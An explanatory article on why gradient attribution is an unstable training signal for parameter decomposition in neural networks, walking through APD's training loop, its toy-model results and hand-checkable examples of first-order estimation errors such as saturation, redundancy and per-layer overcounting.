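# Why gradient attribution is unstable as a training signal for decomposing neural networks

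## What is network decomposition, and what does a gradient attribution estimate?

Network decomposition is the attempt to split a trained neural network into simpler parts that researchers can study one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internals to work out which algorithms it has learned. Some decomposition methods need to know, for every input, which parts the output depends on. Measuring this directly takes too many runs of the network, so Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which a team at Apollo Research published in January 2025, estimated it from gradients. APD recovered the right parts in toy networks, but only after a lot of tuning, and its successors do not train on gradient estimates. It is unclear whether those estimates made APD hard to tune.

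### Weights, outputs and gradients

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input, multiplies it by tables of weights called weight matrices, and applies simple nonlinear functions between the multiplications. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good.

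Training uses a derivative to determine which way to adjust each weight. The derivative is how fast the output changes as that weight changes and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per weight. It takes little compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the derivative of an output with respect to every weight. The gradient is local, meaning that it describes the slope at the weights' present values, and the slope may be quite different far from those values.

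We write x for the input, θ for the list of all the network's weights, and f(x, θ) for the output. If the network has N weights, θ is a point, or vector, in a space with N dimensions.

### Why split a network, and into what?

The obvious parts of a network are the ones its designers put there: neurons, layers, and the attention heads that move information between words. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) points out that these do not always match single, understandable computations. A popular alternative, sparse dictionary learning, splits up the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers on a given input. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead, because they do the computing and activations are the results.

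The approach assumes that a network does not need everything it has learned on every input. *Paper Summary*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt unrelated to Paris, it should be possible to remove that knowledge from the weights without harming the output. If a network is built like this, explaining its behaviour on one input means looking at only a few parts.

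There is some evidence that a language model can be decomposed in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these played any role, and an average of 205 were marked as needed at each position in a text. That average makes the decomposition look somewhat better than it is, because running the model on only the pieces marked as needed raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

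A parameter component is a vector in the same space as θ, with one entry for every weight in the network. Most of its entries can be zero, or its nonzero entries can span several layers. More than one component can contribute to the same weight, and their contributions can have opposite signs. For example, a weight of 2 may be the sum of 3 from one component and −1 from another.

A decomposition is a set of components that sums to θ, and there are infinitely many such sets, nearly all of them useless. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced APD, therefore set three aims:

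- Faithfulness: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- Minimality: on any given input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the third aim, simplicity, a decomposition can meet the other two and still be useless. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the paper, gave an example to Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. A single component equal to the whole network sums to the weights, and every input needs only that one component, but we learn nothing from it. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank, which for a matrix is roughly the number of independent directions it reads from its input and writes to its output. The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. The later methods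 start from rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents, and group them into larger components afterwards. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) note in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the aims can conflict, so in practice a researcher has to decide how much to prioritize each one.

### Testing a component by removing it

Faithfulness is easy to check, since it only takes addition. Minimality is the hard one, because it depends on what the network "needs" on an input, and the natural test of that is ablation: remove the component, run the network again, and see how far the output moves. For a component P on input x, the effect of ablation is

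f(x, θ) − f(x, θ − P).

A difference of zero suggests, but does not prove, that the network did not need P on x. Two components may push the output in opposite directions and cancel, in which case removing both changes nothing although each of them matters. Braun and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the components are specialist networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it, plus one last component equal to θ minus their sum. These components add up to θ exactly, and a single one is enough on every input, but they don't explain how the original network works.

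To rule such cases out, Braun and colleagues require that one can remove any combination of the components a network does not need on an input, fully or partly, without changing the output. The specialist example fails this requirement because leaving in some of the unneeded components would ruin the output.

There are too many combinations to check. Each of C components can be in or out, which gives 2^C settings for every input. Ten components have 1,024 settings and a hundred have about 10^30. For the roughly 10,000 live components of the small language model, the number of settings has about 3,000 digits. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey observe that if components can also be partially removed, there are infinitely many cases to check, because each can be present at any strength between none and full.

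Researchers who prune networks, deleting parts to make them smaller and faster, faced the same problem earlier. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) ran the full search on the first layer of a small image classifier, which has 16 filters and so at most 65,536 combinations. They called the search impractical for anything larger. They also found that repeatedly removing the least important filter did about as well as the full search when only a few filters were removed. Testing parts one at a time can therefore work, but it takes one extra run per component per input. The components also change at every step while a decomposition is being trained, so the measurements would have to be repeated each time.

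### The first-order estimate

Gradient attribution replaces all these runs with a calculation. The mathematics is the Taylor expansion, which predicts the value of a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. If the weights move from θ to θ − P, then

f(x, θ) − f(x, θ − P) = ∇f(x, θ) · P − ½ PᵀHP + further terms.

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The dot means: multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of P and add up the results. H is the table of second derivatives, which records how the slope itself changes as the weights move. A first-order estimate keeps the first term and drops everything after it:

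effect of removing P ≈ ∇f(x, θ) · P.

Gradient attribution estimates how much the output would change if a component were removed, assuming that the slope of the output in the component's direction stays the same until the component is gone. A network with several outputs has one such estimate per output for each component. APD squares these estimates, averages them over the outputs and takes the square root, so its attribution measures the size of the effect but not its sign.

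This saves a great deal of computation, because one backward pass per output yields the gradient, and each component's estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a 2026 paper that prunes individual weights from language models, explains in an appendix that, to first order, the predicted effect of deleting a set of weights is the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each one alone. For C components, C estimates therefore give predictions for all 2^C combinations, but those predictions leave out any interaction between components.

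Before APD, Molchanov and colleagues used the same estimate to score the parts of image classifiers, multiplying the gradient of the error by the weight and squaring the result. On large networks, their scores had a rank correlation above 93% with the measured effects of removing filters. This is good evidence that the estimate can work, but a single filter is a small part of a large network. A parameter component may take up a much larger share of the weights, so the assumption of a constant slope would have to hold over a longer distance.

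A much larger literature applies the same formula to inputs instead of components. This method, called gradient-times-input, estimates how much one pixel or word contributed to an output by multiplying its value x_i by the derivative of the output with respect to x_i. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), described it as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) says that the method treats a complex network roughly as if it were a linear model. The counterpart of ablation for inputs is occlusion, which replaces one input value with a baseline such as zero and runs the network again. Because the arithmetic is the same, findings about gradient-times-input on images and text are directly relevant to gradient attributions for weights.

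### An example where the estimate is exact

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model with two weights. It predicts the capital that two investments will have produced after ten years:

capital = 1.05 × (first investment) + 10 × (second investment).

The weights are θ = (1.05, 10). If $100,000 goes into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the output is $115,000. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is the amount it multiplies, so the gradient is (100,000, 1,000).

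Suppose the component is P = (0, 10), which is the whole second weight. The estimate is 100,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 10 = $10,000. Removing the component leaves 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000, a fall of exactly $10,000. The estimate is also exact for a component that includes part of each weight. For P = (0.05, 4), the estimate is 5,000 + 4,000 = $9,000, and the remaining weights (1, 6) give $106,000, which is $9,000 less than the original $115,000.

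Gradient-times-input also gives $10,000, because the derivative of the capital with respect to the second investment is 10 and that investment was $1,000. Without multiplying by the input, the second investment would look almost ten times as important as the first (10 against 1.05). The gradient alone is the right guide to where to put the next dollar, but it gives a badly wrong account of where the $115,000 came from, since the first investment supplied $105,000 of it.

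The estimate is exact because the model is linear, so the slope is the same everywhere, and H and the dropped terms are zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input, occlusion and the three other methods they study exactly predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs if and only if the model behaves linearly. These methods assign one number to each input, so they can't represent effects that depend on several inputs jointly.

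The problems with gradient attribution in later work have three sources, and the first two arise because real networks are not linear. First, the output may curve as a single component shrinks, so the slope at the start misjudges the total change. The best-known case is saturation, where the slope is close to zero although a large change to the component would matter. Second, components may interact. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6. Removing either weight brings the output to zero, and the estimate for each is correctly 6. The two estimates add up to 12, but removing both weights only lowers the output by 6. Any network with more than one layer contains products like this. The third source is how researchers use the estimate, which is separate from the formula itself.

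### Three uses of the same number

The mildest use of gradient attribution is as a readout, computed after the decomposition has been trained by some other means. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues did this with their language model, drawing graphs of which subcomponents influence which others. They warn that each attribution reduces a nonlinear interaction to one number that holds only for the given input. A mistake in a readout doesn't change the components, and an ablation can expose it. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", for instance, the largest attribution to the word "her" came from one piece of an attention layer. When the researchers removed that piece, the model's top prediction changed to "his". Attribution patching is also a readout. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced it as a fast linear approximation to swapping activations between two prompts.

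APD uses attributions mainly to select components. On each input, it keeps the components with the highest attributions and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Only the ranking matters, so an error that scales every attribution by the same factor does no harm. But an error in the ranking can reinforce itself. Sharkey told Filan that the training step should raise the attributions of the components it selects. If the wrong component is selected, training makes it better at reproducing the output and more likely to be selected again, while the right one isn't trained on that input. Pruning also selects by attribution, but Molchanov and colleagues remove only about 2% of the filters at a time and retrain the network in between, which gives it some chance to recover from a bad choice.

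The riskiest use of gradient attribution is as an attribution objective, where training directly minimizes the attribution as part of the loss. Braun and colleagues describe a version of APD that does this, replacing the selection with a penalty on the attributions. The penalty is meant to lower a component's attribution by making the network stop depending on that component for that input. But training can also lower the attribution, ∇f · P, by turning P into a direction where the slope happens to be zero and the curvature is not. Removing the component would then still change the output, but the loss would not include that change. When the attribution is used as a readout or a selection signal, it is wrong wherever the network happens to make it wrong, whereas training on an attribution objective can reduce the loss by moving components to where the estimate is too low.

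## How did the first parameter decomposition method train on attributions, and what went wrong?

APD leaves the weights of the trained network, called the target network, unchanged. It trains a separate set of C components, which start as random numbers, to meet the three aims. Braun and colleagues tried it on networks so small that they thought they knew the right components in advance.

### One training step

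Each step starts with a batch of inputs, 2,048 of them in most of the experiments. APD runs the target network on every input and then computes the gradient of each output, with one backward pass per output. The dot product of each gradient with a component P_c gives the first-order estimate for that output, and APD combines the estimates for all d outputs into one attribution:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) · Σₒ (∇fₒ(x, θ) · P_c)² ]

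The squaring stops effects on different outputs from cancelling. If removing a component would raise one output by 3 and lower another by 3, the plain average is 0, but this formula gives 3. The target network never changes, so its gradients for a given input stay the same throughout training, and a component's attribution on that input changes only when the component itself changes.

APD then selects components using batch top-k. It pools the attributions from the whole batch and keeps the largest ones, k times as many as there are inputs. This lets some inputs use more components than others. Because k is the average number of components per input, it need not be a whole number. In the smallest experiment k was 0.211, so APD made 432 selections for 2,048 inputs. Most inputs got no component, which is reasonable because about 77% of the inputs in that experiment were all zeros.

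For each input, APD adds up the selected components to get a new set of weights,

κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c,

where s_c(x) is 1 if APD selected component c on input x and 0 if it did not. It then runs the network a second time with these weights only, and computes three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target network's weights and the sum of all the components, selected or not.
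- The minimality loss is the difference between the output with weights κ(x) and the target network's output.
- The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the selected components.

A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Rank has no useful derivative because it is a count, so APD replaces it with the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power (0.9 or 1 in these experiments). The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus β times the minimality loss plus α times the simplicity loss, and the researcher must choose α and β. A final backward pass through this total gives the update to the components.

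In some experiments, the minimality loss also compares activations inside the network. Braun and colleagues added this comparison partly because their attributions were imperfect, and without it the components might produce the right outputs but compute them differently from the target network.

Every APD component is as large as the target network, so 130 components take up 130 times its memory. In the worst case, the memory needed would grow with the square of the number of weights. APD has remained a method for toy models. According to Goodfire, parameter decomposition reached full language models only in 2026, with a later method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

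### How the ranking shapes the components

None of the three losses contains the attribution. It affects them only through s_c(x), an on-off switch that no gradient flows back through. A version with a penalty on attributions did worse in early tests, for reasons the team could not identify.

The switch nevertheless has a great deal of influence, because it determines which components the minimality loss trains on an input. Since κ(x) is a plain sum, the gradient of that loss with respect to a component is

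∂L_min/∂P_c = s_c(x) · ∂L_min/∂κ(x),

and the last factor is the same for every component. On any one input, the minimality loss pushes all the selected components in the same direction and leaves the rest alone. The faithfulness loss depends only on the sum of the components, so it pushes all of them alike as well. If APD selected two components on exactly the same inputs, neither loss would push them apart. Their random starting values and the simplicity loss still could, but the simplicity loss also applies only to selected components. The ranking is therefore most of what turns a set of random vectors into specialists.

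It does this by reinforcing itself. Lee Sharkey explained to Filan how this can help. Early in training, two components may both respond to the same feature of the input, and one will usually have a slightly higher attribution. When only that one is selected, training improves it on inputs with that feature, its attribution on those inputs grows, and it gradually takes over the feature from the other component.

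The same process can entrench a mistake. Suppose that components A and B both contribute to the output on some input, but APD can select only one. Removing A would change the output by 0.9 and removing B would change it by 0.5, but the gradient estimates A's effect at only 0.4. APD selects B and trains it to reproduce the whole output alone, so B acquires weights that A already has. The components' weights now add up to too much in that direction, and the faithfulness loss corrects this by subtracting a little from every component, including A. On this input, the minimality loss then restores what B lost but not what A lost. The next time the input comes up, B's attribution should be higher and A's lower.

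After enough repetitions, B actually performs the computation on that input, so the ranking becomes correct, and ablating B would confirm this. Comparing attributions with ablations after training would not reveal the error, because it is now in the decomposition rather than in the attribution estimate. If B still has its original function on other inputs, it also ends up mixing two computations.

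Batch averaging and the simplicity loss both work against this. A component serves many inputs, and Sharkey argued to Filan that averaging the updates over a batch should favour components that several inputs can share. If the gradient ranks A correctly on most of the inputs that need it, A keeps getting trained and B's extra weights only increase the simplicity loss. Occasional errors should therefore average out. Errors that recur on every input of a certain kind will not, and a first-order estimate may well make such errors, because it is wrong in the same way wherever the network curves in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues, three of the researchers behind APD, write in the paper on its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), that systematic errors in the attributions become systematic biases in the training gradients, and that these can be catastrophic when the right decomposition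 is a very small target.

APD also has no direct way to reduce a component's importance. Filan asked Sharkey whether the team had tried training components to matter less on the inputs where they were dropped. Sharkey thought it might be useful but did not recall trying it.

How often any of this happened is unknown, because Braun and colleagues do not report how the gradient ranking compared with a ranking by real ablations during training. The harmful loop is an inference from the way the losses are built, though it would explain a good deal.

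### What APD found in the toy models

The simplest test was a toy model of superposition, which is the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The network squeezes a list of numbers through a narrow layer and tries to restore it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each number in the input x is a feature that is zero 95% of the time. The small version compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions, and the larger one compresses 40 into 10. When only one feature is active, the network needs only the matching column of W, so the right decomposition has one component per column. These components sum to W, each has rank one, and an input needs only as many of them as it has active features. This is a fair test because standard ways of factoring a matrix cannot find these components. Singular value decomposition, for instance, yields at most 2 components in the small version and 10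 in the larger.

APD found the columns of W, but its versions were too short. Braun and colleagues matched each column with the closest component and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It averaged 0.998 for the small network and 0.996 for the larger one, or errors of about four and five degrees. The components' columns were on average 0.893 times as long as the true ones in the small network and 0.935 times as long in the larger one. Since the components still summed to W, the missing 11% and 6.5% must have ended up in other components. The team suspected that the minimality loss conflicted with the simplicity loss, which makes components smaller as well as simpler. That conflict would shrink the columns even if every attribution were exact.

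The second toy model has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each nonzero only 1% of the time, and for each number x_i it should output x_i + ReLU(x_i). The trained network only approximates this. For an input of 1 it should output 2, but in the case the researchers plotted it gave about 1.6. Several neurons contribute to each function and each neuron contributes to several functions, so looking at single neurons would not separate the functions.

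APD produced a component for each of the 100 functions, using much the same neurons as the target network. To test the components, the researchers ablated a random half of them. The error stayed small when they spared the components that the input needed, and became large when they removed them. But the error sometimes rose even when they spared the right components, because some components also held part of a second function.

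They repeated the experiment with the 50 neurons split over two layers, to see whether APD could find components that span layers. It could, but more of the components now combined two functions.

These results look a little weaker in retrospect. The network has one matrix leading into the neurons and one leading out, and APD split both into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later concluded that the output matrix is a single piece that every input uses, and that APD had split it because k was badly chosen. The arithmetic supports their explanation. About 63% of inputs have at least one active number and would need the shared piece, and on average an input needs one more component for its active numbers. That makes about 1.6 selections per input, but Braun and colleagues had set k to 1.28, which is too few for a decomposition with a shared output piece, even if APD had ranked the components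 perfectly.

### Signs of fragility

In the superposition model with 5 features, APD gave the reported results only when it took attributions from the network formed by the components instead of from the target network. This change did not help in the other experiments. Once the components sum to the target network's weights, the two networks have the same gradients, so the change can only have mattered earlier in training. That fits the idea that early selections determine what a component becomes, though one small network is not much evidence.

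Braun and colleagues found APD particularly hard to train on the hand-coded network, even though the right answer there is unusually clear. Jake Mendel, a co-author, wrote the network's weights to compute four wavy functions of a number, each with its own on-off input and its own ten neurons, so no two functions share a neuron. Minor changes to the settings caused large divergences, and Braun and colleagues describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked from many runs. Even in that decomposition, some components had weights where the target network has none, and some of the weights leading out of the neurons were in the wrong component.

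The paper suggests that this failure may come from the network being hand-coded instead of trained, and adds that the simplicity loss may penalise weights that sit alone in a layer. Sharkey told Filan more directly that the gradient-based attributions were to blame. Neither explanation comes with an experiment that replaces only the attributions.

Components also died during training, meaning that APD no longer selected them for any input in the data. This is expected under the selection rule, because a component that APD never selects gets no minimality gradient that could bring it back. The researchers compensated by starting with extra components: 50 for 40 features, 130 for the 100 functions in one layer, and 200 for the same number in two layers. But Sharkey pointed out that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for splitting up activations, lose parts in the same way. Sparse autoencoders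 don't rank anything by gradient attribution, so dead components are little evidence about whether the attributions were wrong.

Both low and high values of k caused problems. In the network with 100 functions, each input activates one function on average, so 1 is the natural value for k. But the number of active functions varies, and some batches have more than there are selections. With k at 1, more components therefore learned two functions each, which let one selection cover both. With k at 1.28, the selections almost never ran out, but more than a fifth of them were surplus on average. APD filled the surplus with components that the input did not need, and some functions ended up spread over several components. When the researchers then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a substantial minority of the functions. More accurate attributions would not have solved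 this, because the number of selections would still have been wrong.

Sharkey told Filan that the team searched for values of k that gave the known right answer. Nobody could do that with a real network, where the right answer is the thing they are trying to find. The settings in the paper don't suggest a rule that could replace the search:

| Toy network | Components needed by an average input | k | Coefficients of the faithfulness, minimality and simplicity losses |
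|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1, 1, 0.7 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 1, 10, 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 1, 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 2, 7 |
| 4 hand-coded functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.1, 5, 5 |

The second column is the number of features or functions multiplied by the probability that each is active, assuming one component for each. Braun and colleagues chose values of k from 0.5 to 1.28 times that number. They caution that many differences between their settings did not come from careful comparisons, and they expect more uniform settings to work about as well. They found that the learning rate, batch size and length of training mattered little.

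Members of the team differ on which setting mattered most. The APD paper ranks the loss coefficients as most important and k second. Bushnaq and colleagues single out k, saying the results were very sensitive to it. Sharkey told Filan that there were too many settings to get right at once to have a good intuition for any one of them.

Braun and colleagues had fewer such problems in their larger toy models and think the difficulty may resolve itself as networks grow. Their reason is that five features in two dimensions inevitably overlap, and this interference adds noise to everything the components have to reproduce. Sharkey added that vectors have little room to move past each other in two dimensions. He called the version with 40 features easier but still pretty hard.

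Adding layers, by contrast, appears to have made APD less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was sensitive to settings. It also failed on the superposition model when they inserted an extra matrix in the middle that every input uses and that passes its input on unchanged. Language models have many layers, so the improvement from 5 features to 40 is weak evidence that APD would become stable at that scale.

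### The team's diagnosis

Braun and colleagues list inaccurate attributions as one possible reason for the lack of robustness, alongside the interference in small networks. They worry that saturation makes the attributions inaccurate. For example, the softmax, which an attention head uses to divide its attention among the words of a text, saturates when nearly all the attention goes to one word. They suggest replacing the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path, or learning for each input which components can be masked out.

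In its announcement, Apollo Research says that using top-k caused single components to mix several mechanisms, and mentions that limiting the components' rank made the method more stable. Neither point depends on how accurate the attributions are.

The softmax example also cannot explain what went wrong in these experiments, because the toy networks consist of weight matrices and ReLUs, with no attention heads or softmax. If the gradients ranked the components wrongly, some other kind of curvature or interaction must have been the cause.

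## When does a first-order estimate misjudge an ablation?

Saturation is only one way the slope can change as a component shrinks to zero. Several others can occur in networks without a softmax, like those in APD's experiments. The examples below use small, invented networks with numbers simple enough to check by hand. They show how an estimate can go wrong, but not how often it does in trained networks.

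### Saturation

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is steep around z = 0 and almost flat far from it. Suppose a network computes σ(θx) with a single weight θ = 10, to which two components contribute 5 each. For x = 1 the output is σ(10) = 0.99995. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.0000454 at z = 10, so the first-order estimate of the effect of ablating either component is 5 times that, or about 0.00023.

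| Removed | New output | True change | First-order estimate | Estimate including curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.00023 | 0.00079 |
| Both components | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00045 | 0.0027 |

The first-order estimate is about 29 times too small for ablating one component and about 1,100 times too small for ablating both. Adding the curvature term, ½ PᵀHP, barely helps, because the curvature at z = 10 is as close to zero as the slope. Most of the fall in output happens once z is below about 4, and the derivatives at z = 10 barely reflect it.

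Attributions shrink by different factors on different inputs, which distorts APD's ranking because APD compares attributions across a whole batch. For example, if the weight of 10 is treated as a single component, removing it changes the output by 0.5 on the input x = 1 and by 0.23 on x = 0.1. Its attributions on those inputs are 0.00045 and 0.197. The attribution is more than 400 times as large on the second input, even though removing the component has less than half the effect there. If APD could make only a few selections across the batch, it would drop the component on x = 1, where the network depends on it more.

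The same arithmetic applies to attention. An attention head gives each word a score, then uses the softmax to convert the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the words. A word's score comes from comparing its key vector with the head's query, and AtP\* (Kramár et al., 2024) points out that the softmax becomes a sigmoid if only one word's key changes. With two words and scores of 10 and 0, the attention to the first word is e^10/(e^10 + 1), which is σ(10). A component that supplies the whole score of 10 therefore has an attribution close to zero, although removing it would make the head split its attention evenly.

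For attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Integrated gradients would also detect the ablation's effect, because their path from zero crosses the steep part of the softmax curve. The exact recomputation is harder to apply to parameter components, because one component can change the queries, the keys and earlier layers at once.

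### Inactive units

A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so its slope there is zero. Suppose one component sends +3 to a ReLU and another sends −5. The total is −2, the output is 0, and both attributions are 0. This is correct for the first component, because removing it leaves −5 and the output stays at 0. But removing the second raises the output from 0 to 3. Higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion would not correct the estimate, because the ReLU's higher derivatives at −2 are also zero.

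The estimate can also be too large. If the components send +5 and −3, the output is 2 and the slope is 1, so the estimate for the first component is 5. Removing it lowers the output by only 2, because the ReLU stops at zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an extreme case, a ReLU with a fixed offset of −10. When the input is just above 10, removing it would barely change the output, which is already close to zero, but gradient-times-input gives it a contribution of more than 10. When the input is just below 10, the contribution is 0.

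In the first example, the estimate misses inhibition. When a component keeps a neuron switched off, its attribution through that neuron is zero on those inputs. APD would then leave the component out of the reduced network, the neuron would switch on, and the minimality loss would train the selected components to switch it off again. This could move inhibitory weights into components where they don't belong. Biases aren't affected, because APD doesn't split them between components and keeps all of them for every input.

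But a zero gradient at an inactive neuron is often right. According to Braun and colleagues, theories of how networks compute many functions with few neurons predict that unneeded components send some noise into the neurons, and that the nonlinearity filters it out. If a neuron with a bias of −1 receives noise of +0.3 or −0.3, removing the noise doesn't change its output. The estimate fails only when the removed component was keeping the neuron's input below zero.

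### Redundancy

Two parts of a network may each be dispensable as long as the other is present. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂).

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to each input is zero whenever their sum exceeds 1.

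The gradient is correctly zero for each input, since removing either one alone has no effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the output depends on neither. Ablating the parts one at a time leads to the same mistake, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, so APD would have had trouble with such pairs even if it had measured the effect of each individual ablation exactly. Only removing both at once reveals the dependence. The two components in the sigmoid example are nearly redundant, since removing one changes the output by 0.0066 and removing both changes it by 0.5.

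*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the attention mechanism. A head attends to three words with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first word's score makes the softmax move all the attention to the second word, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing the first two words' scores moves the attention to the third word, whose value is 0, so the output falls to 0.

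Their formula for the gradient explains why it is no help. If s_j is the attention weight of word j, v_j its value and o the head's output, the derivative of the output with respect to the word's score simplifies to

∂o/∂a_j = s_j (v_j − o).

For each of the first two words, the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. A score's gradient is zero whenever the word's value equals the average the head already outputs, however much attention the word receives. Softmax saturation does not cause the near-zero attribution here, because weights of 0.5 are in the softmax's steepest region.

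Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model, on a fact-checking task. Removing a head's two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They measured these effects at the attention head instead of the model's final output so that later layers wouldn't hide the difference. The redundancy is therefore real, but this comparison doesn't measure how much of it reaches the output.

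Pruning methods can partly account for redundancy by removing one part and recomputing the scores before removing the next. Once the first of two redundant parts is gone, the second's score may rise to reflect its importance. APD instead computes all attributions from the complete network and makes all its selections for an input at once.

### Cancellation

Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. A neuron in such a network can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may oppose each other. When they nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one of them becomes a large error relative to their sum. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth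 of the true total. If it understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, nearly twice the true total.

Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation between a neuron's routes to the output as a cause of missed neurons in language models. Their correction computes the attributions once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values. Blocking a route stops it from cancelling the others, but the method needs one backward pass per layer. Of the three badly underestimated neurons that benefited most in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

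In APD, cancellation is most likely to matter early in training. The components start as random vectors, so each attribution is a sum over many weights whose positive and negative terms largely cancel. The slope is therefore usually small, and the curvature that the estimate ignores accounts for more of the true effect. The first selections, which training then reinforces, may depend on estimation errors as much as on real differences between components.

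Cancellation between two separate components is less of a problem. Ablating both together changes nothing, but each component still has a large attribution, so the attributions are more informative here than the joint ablation.

### Counting an effect once per layer

Take again the network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, but put both weights into one component, P = (2, 3). For an input of 1, the gradient is (3, 2), so the estimate is

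3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

Removing the component lowers the output from 6 to 0, so its true effect is 6. The estimate counts the same effect twice, once for each layer.

The general rule follows from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Consider a network with L weight matrices, ReLUs between them and no biases. If we multiply all its weights by a positive number t, each matrix contributes a factor of t. The ReLUs pass these factors on, because ReLU(tz) = t · ReLU(z). The output therefore grows by t^L:

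f(x, tθ) = t^L f(x, θ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

∇f(x, θ) · θ = L · f(x, θ).

The left side is the gradient attribution of a component that contains the whole network. The true effect of ablating it is f(x, θ), because the output is zero without any weights, so the estimate is L times too large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) proves the identity by working through the layers. It also shows that the input multiplied by its gradient equals the output, without the factor of L, because scaling the input scales the output by the same factor however many layers there are. This error therefore doesn't appear in studies of gradient-times-input. It arises only when we attribute to weights in several layers.

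The error depends on how much of each layer a component contains. If a component holds a share p of the first weight and a share q of the second, the estimate is (p + q) times the output, and the true effect is (p + q − pq) times the output. When both shares are 10%, the estimate is 0.20 times the output and the true effect is 0.19 times, which is close enough. When both are 100%, the estimate is 2 times the output, twice the true effect. A well-separated component should contain nearly all the weights that the network uses for that component's function, at least on inputs where no other function is active. The estimate therefore overcounts by close to the maximum for the components that a decomposition method is trying to find.

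A method that looks for components spanning several layers has to compare them with single-layer components, and overcounting favors the components that span more layers. Suppose a one-layer component has a true effect of 8 and a two-layer component has a true effect of 6. Their attributions are 8 and 12, so if APD could select only one, it would select the less important component. A component that filled four consecutive layers could have an attribution four times its true effect.

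If training penalises attributions instead of ranking them, the bias works against components that span layers. When the penalty is the sum of the attributions, the mechanism made of 2 and 3 has a penalty of 12 whether it is one component or two (6 + 6), so the penalty doesn't favour keeping it together. A penalty on the true effects would be 6 for one component and 12 for two. Braun and colleagues also allowed for raising each attribution to a power below 1, which favours larger components, but a power of 0.9 only changes the penalties to 9.4 for one component and 10.0 for two.

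How much this mattered in APD's own experiments depends on the network:

- The superposition network uses the matrix W twice, once to compress the input and once to restore it. When a single feature is active, the estimate counts the matching column of W twice on that feature's output. A neighbouring column only interferes with a different output and counts once. Once the components are roughly right, overcounting therefore favours the correct one.
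- In the network that computes 100 functions in one layer of neurons, the correct component for each function spans the matrices leading into and out of the neurons. All of them have roughly the same factor of 2, which leaves their ranking unchanged.
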